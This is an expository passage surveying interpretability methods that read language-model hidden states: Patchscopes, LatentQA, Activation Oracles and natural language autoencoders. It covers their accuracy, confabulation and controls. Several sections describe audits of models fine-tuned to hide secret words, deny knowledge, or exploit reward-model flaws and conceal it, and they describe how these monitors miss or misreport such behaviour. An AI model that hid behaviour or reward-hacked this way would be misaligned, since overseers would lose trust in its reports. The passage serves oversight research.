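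The correct answers in the last row could come from recall or from guessing. With ten possible answers, a single random guess is right 10% of the time, and Patchscopes had many attempts. LIT had only one attempt per state and got 45% of the foods, which is harder to explain by guessing unless a few foods were very common. The reading model's ability to recall facts explains some of the differences between attributes. Before it was trained as a reader, it could recall 93% of the foods but only 14% of the countries, and LIT got 12% of the countries. But it could also recall 97% of the sports, and LIT got only 26% of them, so recall can't have worked equally well for every attribute.

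The middle row is more ambiguous than Li and colleagues suggest. They take it to mean that a reader succeeds when its knowledge overlaps with the inspected model's. But the people in this test were not among the 160 that the reading model had learned about, so it had no facts about them to recall. It had learned only the vocabulary, such as "Zephyrball" and "Veloria". It may have guessed among the familiar answers, or the new vocabulary may have let it express information that the states already contained. A logistic probe trained on the same kind of states averaged 25%, no better than LIT, so its result doesn't help much in deciding between these explanations.

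A further experiment gives clearer evidence that the reading model recalls facts itself. It uses the shuffled facts and a target prompt made up of names and their attributes, with states from the first ten layers. When the reading model hadn't learned the facts, accuracy was 1% to 3%, and it made hardly any difference whether the inspected model had learned them. When both models had learned them, accuracy was already 31% with states from layer 1 and peaked at 35%. In layer 1 the inspected model has only begun to combine the parts of the name, so it is very unlikely to have retrieved the person's favourite board game. The reading model must have identified the person and recalled the game from its own training.

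One supplementary experiment suggests the opposite. The source text lists a person's shuffled attributes and ends with "Their name is", and the reading model has to produce the name. The reading model had learned only the original attributes, so it couldn't identify the person from its own knowledge. It never got any part of a name right when it used states from an inspected model that had also learned only the original attributes. With states from a model that had learned the shuffled ones, it got part of the name right in up to 14% of cases, with the best results from the last two layers tested.

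These names must have come at least partly from the hidden states, since the reading model was the same in both conditions. Li and colleagues explain that the inspected model was about to write the person's first name anyway, and that the target pass merely finished this prediction. The readings never contained a full name. The researchers suggest using the logit lens for this purpose, which is sensible, but the result also shows that a hidden state can supply a fact the reading model lacks if the inspected model has already retrieved the fact and is about to write it.

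### Replies to these experiments

Ghandeharioun and colleagues claim only that the target pass in Patchscopes can decode information from a state, not that the state stores it. This is a rather weak claim. If a reader outputs "Pakistan" when given a state from a model that has learned "France", then "Pakistan" is decodable in this sense, and the method has worked as defined. The result would still mislead someone who wants to know what the inspected model has learned about Mohammad Aziz.

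A stronger reply is that most Patchscopes experiments use the same model for the source and target passes, so the recalled knowledge belongs to the model being inspected. If GPT-J names New York as the largest city in the United States during a target pass, then GPT-J can recall that fact. But it remains uncertain whether the model had retrieved the fact at the source layer, or would have retrieved it at all when processing the source text. This uncertainty matters a great deal for questions about what the model was representing at a particular moment. It hardly matters for whether the model can recall a fact such as the capital of Peru, though ordinary prompting would test that more easily.

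This reply doesn't cover readers that are used to inspect modified versions of a model. *Activation Oracles* trains its readers on the states of one base model and then uses them to inspect fine-tuned variants, without further training on those variants. PersonaQA has the same setup. This case is also the most interesting for safety research, where someone may want to know what a model learned from a particular set of training data.

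A failed reading also doesn't show that the fact is absent from the state. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates the presence of a concept in a hidden state from the reader's ability to express it in the intended words. The invented version of PersonaQA is an extreme test of that ability, because to answer "Zephyrball" the reader has to produce a word it has never encountered. A state could represent the sport without representing how to spell its name. The zeros on this version are therefore weaker evidence of absence than the low scores on the shuffled version, where the answers are ordinary words such as "France" and "skiing".

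The source prompt may be a bigger problem. Li and colleagues chose "My name is" plus the name so that no method would have an advantage, reasoning that such a prompt should contain the factual information about the person. But completing this prompt doesn't require a country or a favourite drink. The check that confirmed the inspected model's knowledge used prompts that the fact itself would complete, such as a name followed by "is from". A model may be able to recall a fact when prompted for it and still not retrieve it by layer 15 when the prompt only gives a name.

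The causal tracing experiments by Meng and colleagues give some reason to expect retrieval at a subject's last token, since restoring a middle-layer state there had a large effect on the answer. But in those experiments, the subject was followed by a request for a specific fact. It is unclear whether the PersonaQA facts were present in the states that LIT and Patchscopes received. The logistic probe could have settled this by finding them, but it got only 25% in a setting where the inspected model could recall 91% of the foods and 97% of the sports. The facts may have been missing from the states, or the probe may have been too weak, since it was trained on 160 people for just five iterations.

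If the facts were missing, the readers could not have been expected to report them, but the answers they gave instead would still be a problem. When a reader outputs "Pakistan" for a state that contains no country, the researcher gets a false statement about the inspected model's training, and nothing in the output shows that the reader supplied the country itself. Doubts about the source prompt also don't affect the experiment with the untrained inspected model, where the facts were certainly absent and the readers produced them anyway.

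Finally, all the models in this study had about 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues mention this as a limitation and leave open whether larger models would give more faithful readings. A larger reading model may be better at using what a state contains, but it has also learned more and writes more convincing guesses.

### Later evidence

*Activation Oracles* reports that trained readers can recover knowledge that exists only in the inspected model's weights. One test uses 20 models, each fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word without stating it. The source prompts don't contain the word. The reader was never trained on states from a fine-tuned model, yet it named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

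Recall can't easily explain this result, because the reading model's weights don't indicate which word a particular model is hiding. The secrets are common words such as "gold" and "moon", so the reader doesn't have to produce an unfamiliar name, as it did with Zephyrball. The inspected model is also likely to represent the word while it responds, since its whole task is to give hints about it. Together with the PersonaQA results, this suggests that readers can report facts that aren't in their own weights when the inspected model is actively using them. But the reader named the word in only 21% of cases.

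Some of the hidden information in these tests isn't privileged in the strict sense. The readers matched or beat the best prompting methods on only two of the study's three kinds of secret. For the third, a researcher would have learned more by prompting the inspected model, for example by having it continue a user's message that begins with "The secret is".

Adam Karvonen, the first author of *Activation Oracles*, also co-wrote *Building Better Activation Oracles*, which concedes part of the criticism. It lists hallucination and vagueness as important problems of current readers and notes that they are hard to evaluate because a reader can do well by recovering the source text, which is called text inversion. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) cites this work and that of Li and colleagues, and says it is contested whether such descriptions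 reflect the inspected model's internals or the knowledge of the model that writes them.

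## Models trained to read hidden states

Without fine-tuning, a reading model has never received a hidden state in place of a word, so the target prompt has to make the insertion look like something familiar, such as the next name in a list. Fine-tuning removes this constraint by training the model on many hidden states, each paired with a question and its correct answer. The target prompt can then be a plain question, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", preceded by placeholders for the hidden states.

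Training a model to read hidden states should make its readings more accurate, because the trained model learns to use vectors from a model's middle layers in its own first layers. But it also learns which answers usually follow which questions, which helps it guess the answer when the states don't contain it.

### LatentQA

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, introduced the LIT reader that Li and colleagues later tested. The main problem was finding correct answers to train on, since nobody knows what a given hidden state contains. Pan and colleagues solved it by starting each training text with an instruction they could ask about, such as "Imagine you are a pirate". An ordinary user message follows, such as "What color is the sky?", and then a reply in character. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the dialogues and the questions about them. For the pirate, one question is "How will the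 assistant speak?" and the answer is "Like a pirate". The dataset has 16,732 items: 8,703 about information in the prompt, 4,670 about goals and 3,359 about personas.

For part of the data, Pan and colleagues withhold the instruction's states and insert only those from the user's message, with or without the reply. If the reader always got the instruction's states, it could just recover the instruction's words. The tokens of the message and reply come after the instruction, so attention has carried some of the instruction's content into their states.

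The inspected model in the main experiments is Llama 3 8B, and the reader starts as a copy of it. States from layer 15 go in at layer 0 of the reader, a pair that Pan and colleagues chose after trying others. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid H, q, y_{<t})$$

where $H$ stands for the inserted states, $q$ for the question and $y_t$ for the tokens of the right answer. This is the ordinary loss for predicting text, applied only to the answer.

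The reader averaged 70% on the six relations from the attribute experiments, compared with 32% for Patchscopes and 38% for linear probes, even though none of these questions were in its training data. The comparison with probes means little, because Ghandeharioun and colleagues measured the probe scores on a different model, GPT-J. Li and colleagues also found, using their text-only baseline, that a model can answer such questions equally well from the source text.

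A second test is more convincing. Pan and colleagues told the inspected model to pretend to be one of 25 famous people or characters and gave it the same five everyday requests for every persona. The reader got only the states from the user's messages, so it had to identify the persona from the states rather than the text. On a harder list of 25 scientists, the reader beat GPT-4 by 18.7 percentage points, even though GPT-4 was also given the replies. On the easier, mixed list, it led by 2.7 points. In one dialogue, the model plays Claude Shannon and writes a sentence about a codebreaker. The text alone would fit Alan Turing equally well, but the reader answers that the assistant's most famous discovery is information theory. The reader may have recalled the discovery from its own weights, but it must have identified Shannon from the states.

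*Building Better Activation Oracles* criticises this training set for rewarding guesses. Pan and colleagues acknowledge the risk themselves, since nobody checked whether the inserted states contain the answers.

### Activation Oracles

*Activation Oracles* keeps this approach and broadens the training to about a million examples of three kinds. The first is the LatentQA data, and the second is seven classification tasks turned into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive. In the third, which makes up about 60% of the mixture, the reader receives the states of up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to produce up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. These examples need no labels because the answers come from the text itself. They also train the reader to recover source text, which makes its later successes harder to interpret.

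The target prompt names the source layer, then has one "?" as a placeholder for each state, then the question. At layer 1, the reader adds each state $v$ to the placeholder's own state $h$ after rescaling it to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This removes the need to search for a scale, which was a serious problem for untrained readers, but it also discards the original length of $v$. The researchers add the vector to the placeholder's state because replacing that state made the reader's states grow too much during training. The placeholder's own state remains in the sum, but it carries no information about the source, and training gives the reader many chances to learn to ignore it.

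The secret-word test, in which the oracle named 21% of the words, was one of four auditing tasks. In another, Llama 3.3 70B follows an instruction written in its prompt in base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. The instruction is secret only from someone who can't see the prompt, because anyone can decode base64.

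The third task uses models that infer the user's gender but deny knowing it. The oracle beat the earlier methods here too. A reader trained only on the LatentQA data reached 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best, so a single training run can be misleading. For all three kinds of secret, the researchers wrote two questions and used the one that worked better on separate validation prompts.

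The fourth task used models fine-tuned on harmful advice about finance, extreme sports or medicine, mixed with ordinary chats. The oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned model's states and the original model's states on the same harmless text, along with the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An auditing agent then used the answer to work out what the fine-tuning had changed. The agent scored 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier method that needs about 100 trial runs of tuning for each model. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject, such as risky finance. Higher scores require noticing that the model is misaligned more generally, and most of these models weren't.

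*Activation Oracles* also repeats the PersonaQA experiment, with 100 invented people whose attributes don't match their names. With open-weight models, the untrained reader got about 5% of the attributes right and the full oracle about 14%. With Claude Haiku 3.5 as both the inspected and the reading model, accuracy reached 35%, but the choice of training mixture made no clear difference. The reader hadn't learned these facts, so its improvement over the untrained reader suggests that it read some of them from the hidden states, though it missed most. The inspected models' own knowledge was also fragile, since they answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did hardly better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

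Variety in training seems to matter as well as quantity. Ten of the 12 combinations of model and test did best with the full mixture. With the total held at 400,000 examples, adding the text-prediction task still improved most scores, even though it replaced some of the question-and-answer examples.

### Natural language autoencoders

Both of these readers learn from questions, mostly about the text, whose answers researchers already have. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a reader without questions. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a short introduction to the method, explains that nobody can directly check whether a description of a hidden state is accurate, so the researchers count it as good if another model can rebuild the state from it.

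The method uses two copies of the inspected model.

1. The verbalizer gets the hidden state $h$ in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$ of a few paragraphs.
2. The reconstructor gets only $z$. It consists of the model's layers up to the one that $h$ came from, plus a learned affine map that turns its state at the last token into an estimate $\hat{h}$.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring $\hat{h}$ closer to $h$. Reinforcement learning adjusts the verbalizer to write descriptions that make $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ small.

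The quality measure is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average state. A reconstructor that always returns the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

When training starts from plain copies, the verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of each text. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions keep the style of the summaries throughout. So the method needs no labels for individual states, but another model's guesses about what hidden states contain shape its output.

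One experiment tests whether the descriptions correspond to anything the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 is given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completes the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the state at the line break already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's state at the line break. When the addition was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", though the intervention succeeded only about half the time.

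This could just mean that a vector built from the word "mouse" makes the model write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewards even numbers, the user asks for an odd one, and the model usually gives an even one without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adding the resulting vector made odd numbers much more common. The edited words contain no numbers, so the description seems to capture something that influences the choice.

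Researchers at Anthropic also use the descriptions to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any of them mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of responses were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both about designing evaluations. Because there is no independent record of what the model believed, the researchers checked that the measure fell when they made the test prompts more realistic, and that it rose or fell when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. They use the measure to compare conditions, because a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested.

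### What good reconstruction proves

The reconstructor receives only the description, not the source text or the original state. Anything it recovers beyond the average state must come from the description, so a high FVE rules out a vague description that would fit any state equally well. Patchscopes and Activation Oracles offer no comparable guarantee.

However, the score rates the description as a whole. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the score compares vectors, while the reader of a description wants to know whether its claims are true. A false claim can easily improve the score. For example, if a state represents Korean royal history and the verbalizer names a king the text doesn't mention, the reconstructor will produce a vector typical of texts about Korean kings, which is close to the right one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found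 signs of this when they deleted single claims. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the topic hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. The effect of deleting any one claim was too noisy to show whether that claim was true.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares descriptions of hidden states with falsified versions that change one claim and leave the rest alone. The original descriptions identified their own state from a set 95.0% of the time, and the falsified ones did so 94.9% of the time. A description can therefore identify its state almost perfectly and still be wrong about a detail that matters to a researcher. In direct comparisons over 35 conversations, the score ranked the true version above a false one 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. The standard error was 6.7 points, so even this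 small advantage is uncertain.

The two models could also develop a private code, since they train together and the reward doesn't require them to use words with their ordinary meanings. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes such codes as wording that works only for the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer, and detects them by switching to an independent reconstructor. It also distinguishes whether reversing a claim makes the reconstruction worse from whether the claim is true of the source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own models by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

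The summaries used at the start also seem to have a lasting influence. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) varies this first stage for a Qwen model. According to a summary by Lek, Xia and colleagues in a paper on confabulation, different starting points led to similar reconstruction accuracy but to descriptions that differed in plausibility. When two descriptions of a state allow equally good reconstruction, the reconstruction score can't be used to pick the more plausible one.

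### How much of a description is false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare the claims in descriptions with the source text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names, quotations and other details. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. False claims were common, and their rate changed little during training.

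Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, got less reassuring results with open-weight models. They split each description into single claims and had a language model check whether the source text supports each claim, contradicts it or does neither. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, and these claims took up more than half of the descriptions' text.

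The same descriptions were still useful. A second language model that saw only the description could answer questions about the source's topic, sentiment or grammar with 79% to 86% accuracy, and it picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In one example, the source gives a musician's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly says that the passage is about someone's real name, but it gives three invented names instead.

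Lek and colleagues also retrained autoencoders for three models and found that a "confabulation index" rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between the index and FVE. Half of the index consists of writing defects, such as repetition and contradictions, which grew by 0.71 to 1.00 per description. Unsupported claims increased by at most 11 percentage points, a much smaller relative change, so the index probably rose mainly because the writing got worse. The result therefore differs less from the original work, where the rate stayed flat, than the correlations suggest, and the different models and judge may explain part of the difference.

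Comparing claims with the source text also counts some correct readings as false. In the rabbit example, the text up to the line break doesn't mention a rabbit, so the judge would mark the claim as unsupported, even though the model was about to write the word. The percentages don't separate these readings from actual errors, such as invented names for a musician.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. For states of length 1, the lowest possible average error for a description $z$ is

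$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all states that could have led to $z$. Imagine that a state can point up, down, left or right with equal probability. A description that says "horizontal" excludes two of the four, which is real information. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the error stays at 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for it.

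Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the state along with the description and asks it to remove the noise. The description "horizontal" is now useful because it can tell the reconstructor that the state pointed right rather than up when the noise leaves this unclear. The more the description helps at different noise levels, the more reward the verbalizer gets. The table compares Flow-NLA with the ordinary method.

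| Inspected model | Training | Questions about the source (% right) | Claims without support (%) | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 79.7 | 83.7 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 71.9 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Ordinary | 84.2 | 77.8 | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 60.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Ordinary | 77.5 | 81.3 | 1.50 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 72.8 | 0.75 |

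Flow-NLA is clearly better on both kinds of error and about as informative, but the source text doesn't support most of its claims. The new reward doesn't use the source text either, so a false detail that helps remove the noise still raises the reward.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also reduce false claims and let the verbalizer use states from several layers and positions. They tested autoencoders on auditing tasks, such as noticing that a model silently made something up. All their scores improved early in training, but some of the auditing scores got worse as training continued. This is another reason not to use reconstruction alone to decide when to stop training.

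### Recovering the text before asking about it

When a reader such as an Activation Oracle gives a wrong answer, it may have failed to extract the information from the hidden state, or it may have extracted it and answered badly. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) separate extraction from answering with a method called AVPO. One model reconstructs a text from the hidden state of its last token, without seeing the questions. A second, frozen model answers the questions from the reconstruction, without seeing the hidden state or the original text.

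The first model begins by learning to reproduce source texts of up to 64 tokens. Zhao and colleagues then have it write eight reconstructions for each state and rank them by a score. The score depends on whether another model can use the reconstruction to answer one question about the gist and one about a detail, and on how many names and numbers match the source. They then train the first model to make high-scoring reconstructions more likely than low-scoring ones, and repeat this for several rounds.

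The comparison used hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B and the best layer for each method. Scores run from 0 to 1. UAV is another trained reader that answers questions directly.

| Method | Gist | Detail | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| SelfIE | 0.108 | 0.132 | 0.120 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.380 | 0.465 | 0.423 |
| LatentQA | 0.422 | 0.527 | 0.475 |
| UAV | 0.454 | 0.531 | 0.492 |
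| AVPO, first stage only | 0.415 | 0.500 | 0.458 |
| AVPO, four rounds | 0.593 | 0.624 | 0.608 |
| AVPO, four rounds, read by Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.623 | 0.624 |

The gap between trained and untrained readers is strikingly large. In the last row, a smaller model from another family even reads Llama's states slightly better than Llama does. Ministral's failure to read Llama's states in the experiments by Li and colleagues was therefore not inevitable, although AVPO had to learn a function $f$ much more complex than an affine map.

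AVPO's lead may be overstated. Qwen3 32B both supplied the training scores and judged the final test, so the method may have adapted to that judge's preferences. The text of the reconstructions also got worse. The share consisting largely of repeated phrases rose from 0.6% to 28% after four rounds, and reached 56% with states from a larger Mistral model.

With AVPO, a researcher can read the reconstruction to see what an answer is based on, an advantage that doesn't depend on the judge. The frozen model can also decline to answer when the reconstruction doesn't help. After four rounds it answered 93% of questions, while the Activation Oracle answered 99.9% and was wrong more often. But a language model writes the reconstruction and can fill gaps with likely names. Training also rewards agreement with the source text, so AVPO deliberately recovers the input, which critics suspect other readers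 of doing by accident. This makes it useful for finding out what a state preserves of its input, but not for finding something the input doesn't mention.

### Failures in use

Models trained to read hidden states have often disappointed researchers who tried them on new problems. In one set of trials, an Activation Oracle answered questions about the written reasoning of Qwen3 32B, and a language model judged 49% of the oracle's answers to be vague or generic. When asked which number the target model was about to give for an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept naming 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8,369.

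A more careful test used two versions of each problem, one with a necessary piece of information and one without it. The researchers picked 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in the reasoning for both versions. The hidden states at these phrases should have differed even though the words were identical, because only one version could be solved. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions for 53 of the 54 phrases. It seems to have relied on the words it could recover, though the hidden states at such phrases may not represent that something is missing.

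The oracle can answer some questions without reading any hidden states. The same researchers asked it about topics that Qwen avoids for political reasons, such as the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square. It revealed censored facts even when no states were inserted, and sometimes revealed more than it did with them. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it has the same knowledge, and the fine-tuning had apparently weakened the censorship.

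Fraser-Taliente and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they trained their verbalizers to answer questions. Rewording a question moved scores by up to 10 points in either direction. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, the verbalizer explained the model's behaviour with an invented story about memorable brand names. They argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer, because a question gives the verbalizer something to build a story around. For example, if a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is an easy guess. Their autoencoder had no such hint when it mentioned Russian before an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian.

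*Building Better Activation Oracles* finds that some of the poor results come from how researchers score the answers. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" by default, which made their accuracy on a test for flattery 50%, no better than chance. But when a flattering case was compared with an honest one, the oracles leaned more strongly towards "Yes" on the flattering case 83% of the time. This means the states carried the information and the oracles used it, but not enough to change their answers.

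Besides its new training questions, the same work uses states from five neighbouring layers and inserts them more strongly. The new oracles are much less vague, but only slightly more accurate. Repeated sampling does more to reduce invented answers. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers took ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained.

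Agreement doesn't protect against a reader that is consistently wrong. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* studies versions of Qwen3 8B that each hide one word, such as "leaf" or "moon". The researchers trained an oracle on top of each of these models, as an auditor might do with a suspicious model, whereas the reader in the original *Activation Oracles* experiment was trained on an unmodified model. These oracles became worse specifically at naming the word their own model hides, and they were usually confident in their wrong answers. An oracle trained on the unmodified model could still name the word from the same states.

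The failing oracles had found the word, since a linear probe could recover it from their own hidden states late in the target pass. But the word became less and less likely towards the output. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in some middle layers partly restored the answers. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the model that hides "leaf" suppressed only "leaf", presumably because it had inherited the tendency never to say that word. These results come from one base model and artificial secrets, so it is unclear how often this would happen with a model that hides something more complicated.

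Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits known flaws in the reward models from its training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and hides that behavior. The autoencoder started as a copy of this model, yet its descriptions mentioned exploiting these flaws, sometimes even on unrelated prompts. With these descriptions, an auditing agent could identify the root cause of the behavior without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed.

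The verbalizer's weights contained the relevant facts from the start, because the model had learned them from invented documents about a study at Oxford, so it could have recalled them without finding them in the hidden states. But autoencoders for a later layer of the same model described individual habits, such as the chocolate, and didn't mention reward models. If the verbalizer were only recalling what it had learned, the choice of layer should have made much less difference.

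## Controls that show where an answer came from

A control repeats a reading with one thing changed, so that a change in the answer has only one possible cause. The comparison between layers of Claude Haiku 3.5 only approximates a control, because changing the layer also changed the autoencoder, which was trained separately for each layer.

### Taking the state out

The simplest control is to run the target prompt without inserting any hidden states. The reading model and sampling settings stay the same, and the placeholder keeps its own hidden state. If the answer still appears, the prompt and the reading model's knowledge are enough to produce it. The Activation Oracle that revealed censored facts with no states inserted failed this control.

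Passing this control rules out a guess from the prompt, but it doesn't rule out recall by the reading model. The control uses an ordinary "x", which doesn't name anything whose facts the model could recall.

In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured recall by putting the plain word where the hidden state would go. In their example, the source text describes a purple broccoli, and the target prompt is "The color of x is green or purple?" The comparison prompt replaces "x" with "broccoli" to show what the model would say about broccoli in general. Patchscopes was less likely to report the colour given in the source text when the model strongly associated the object with a different colour. Its success rate was 12% to 28% lower than for other objects, depending on the model.

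Gong and colleagues also use the comparison prompt to correct the reading. If $l(T)$ stands for the logits with the state inserted and $l(T^*)$ for those with the plain word, the corrected distribution is

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\, l(T) - \alpha\, l(T^*)\big]$$

This improved results by up to 33% in relative terms, but it can overcorrect. Suppose green leads purple by 3 when the reading model is given the plain word and by 1 when it is given the state. With $\alpha = 1$, green's corrected lead is $2 \cdot 1 - 3 = -1$, and the answer becomes purple. The state may really represent purple, or the reading model may just recognise the inserted vector less clearly as broccoli, which would also shrink green's lead. The right answer in this colour test is always the less usual colour, so both cases count as successes. Testing states from a sentence about a green broccoli would distinguish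 between the two.

### Inserting a vector without content

An insertion might change the output merely because it disturbs the reading model. To test this, a researcher can insert a vector of zeros, or a random vector $r$ of the same length as the real state $h$:

$$r = \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

Here $g$ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution. The prompt, the placeholder and the target layer stay the same. Matching the length matters because scale alone can change a reading. The reader in *Activation Oracles* already matches the length, but it can't take a vector of zeros because it divides by the vector's length.

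*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses random vectors as a control in a related experiment, which pushes a model's states along one direction to change the language it writes in. The states have 2,048 dimensions, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to the chosen one, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.02$. If random pushes of the same size also changed the language, the change would be due to the disturbance rather than the chosen direction.

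Readings can pass the random-vector control fairly easily. Real hidden states share features that random vectors lack, so a reading model might give the same stock answer to every real state and nonsense to every random vector, which would make the stock answer look like a genuine reading.

### Inserting a state from another text

A better control is to replace the original state with one from an unrelated source prompt, taken from the same layer and a similar position, and leave everything else unchanged. If the second prompt also produces "an anxious user" from the states of a recipe and a tax form, it probably produces that answer for almost any text. Repeating the swap with many unrelated texts gives a false-positive rate to compare with the original result.

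Unrelated texts still leave one weakness, because a reader that recovers only the topic will pass. Lek and colleagues therefore compare texts that are nearly the same, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They ask a judge model who lent the book and give it either the description of the right state, $z$, or the description of the other one, $z'$. The score for the right answer $y$ is

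$$\log \frac{p(y \mid z)}{p(y \mid z')}$$

A description that mentions only the lending of a book scores 0. The retrained autoencoders had average scores between 0.6 and 1.1 at the start of reinforcement learning, and these rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred updates. The higher range corresponds to probability ratios of about 3 to 11. So the descriptions contain details specific to the hidden state they describe, even though the source doesn't support most of their claims.

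Another control is to keep the text the same and change the model being inspected. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran the same text through a fine-tuned model and the original, subtracted one state from the other and had an autoencoder describe the difference. For most of the models trained to conceal a secret word, the descriptions revealed it. The most informative positions came before the user's message, where the text is only a standard system prompt and the chat format, so the text can't have supplied the word.

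They also checked whether association could explain the answers. They combined states as in the analogy "king − man + woman", where the description should mention a queen. Since "woman" alone could lead to "queen", they also read the state of that single word. In the analogies where the single word never led to the target, 77% to 82% of descriptions of the combined vector still mentioned it, compared with 80% to 87% over all analogies.

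### A score for each word

These controls compare whole answers, but a state may be responsible for only part of a sentence. Chen and colleagues define a relevancy score for each token $t_i$ of a SelfIE reading:

$$r_i = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

$I$ is the target prompt and $t_{<i}$ is the part of the answer already written. The first probability comes from the run with the state $h$ inserted, and the second from a run with the placeholder left unchanged. Both runs have the same preceding words, so the score measures what the state adds beyond those words.

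Their example is the reading "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The probabilities in this table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Word | With the state | Without the state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.399 |
| Everest | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| is | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| a | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| popular | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| tourist | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
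| attraction | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

With these numbers, the name depends on the hidden state, but the model would have written the remark about tourism after the name anyway.

A high score shows that a word depends on the state, but not that the state contains the fact. If the target prompt is "The city that is home to x", the probability of "Seattle" might be 0.60 with the Space Needle's state and 0.01 without it. The score would be 0.59 even if the state represented only the tower and not Seattle, because the model could recall the city from the tower but not without it.

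Low scores are ambiguous as well. The state may represent tourism, but once the answer contains "Mount Everest is a popular", the word "tourist" is likely with or without the state. A rare word can also get a low score even when the state greatly affects its probability. If the state raises that probability from 0.001 to 0.05, the increase is fiftyfold, but the score is only 0.049.

The second probability could be measured with a state from another text instead of the untouched placeholder. This would keep a word from scoring highly just because any real state makes it more likely.

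### Allowing for repeated attempts

A control also has to get as many chances as the reading. When a correct answer at any target layer counts, as in most of the Patchscopes tests by Li and colleagues, each state gets 32 attempts on Llama 3.1 8B. Even a 1% chance of a lucky hit per output would then add up to

$$1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 0.275$$

if the outputs were independent. They are correlated, so this figure is only a guide.

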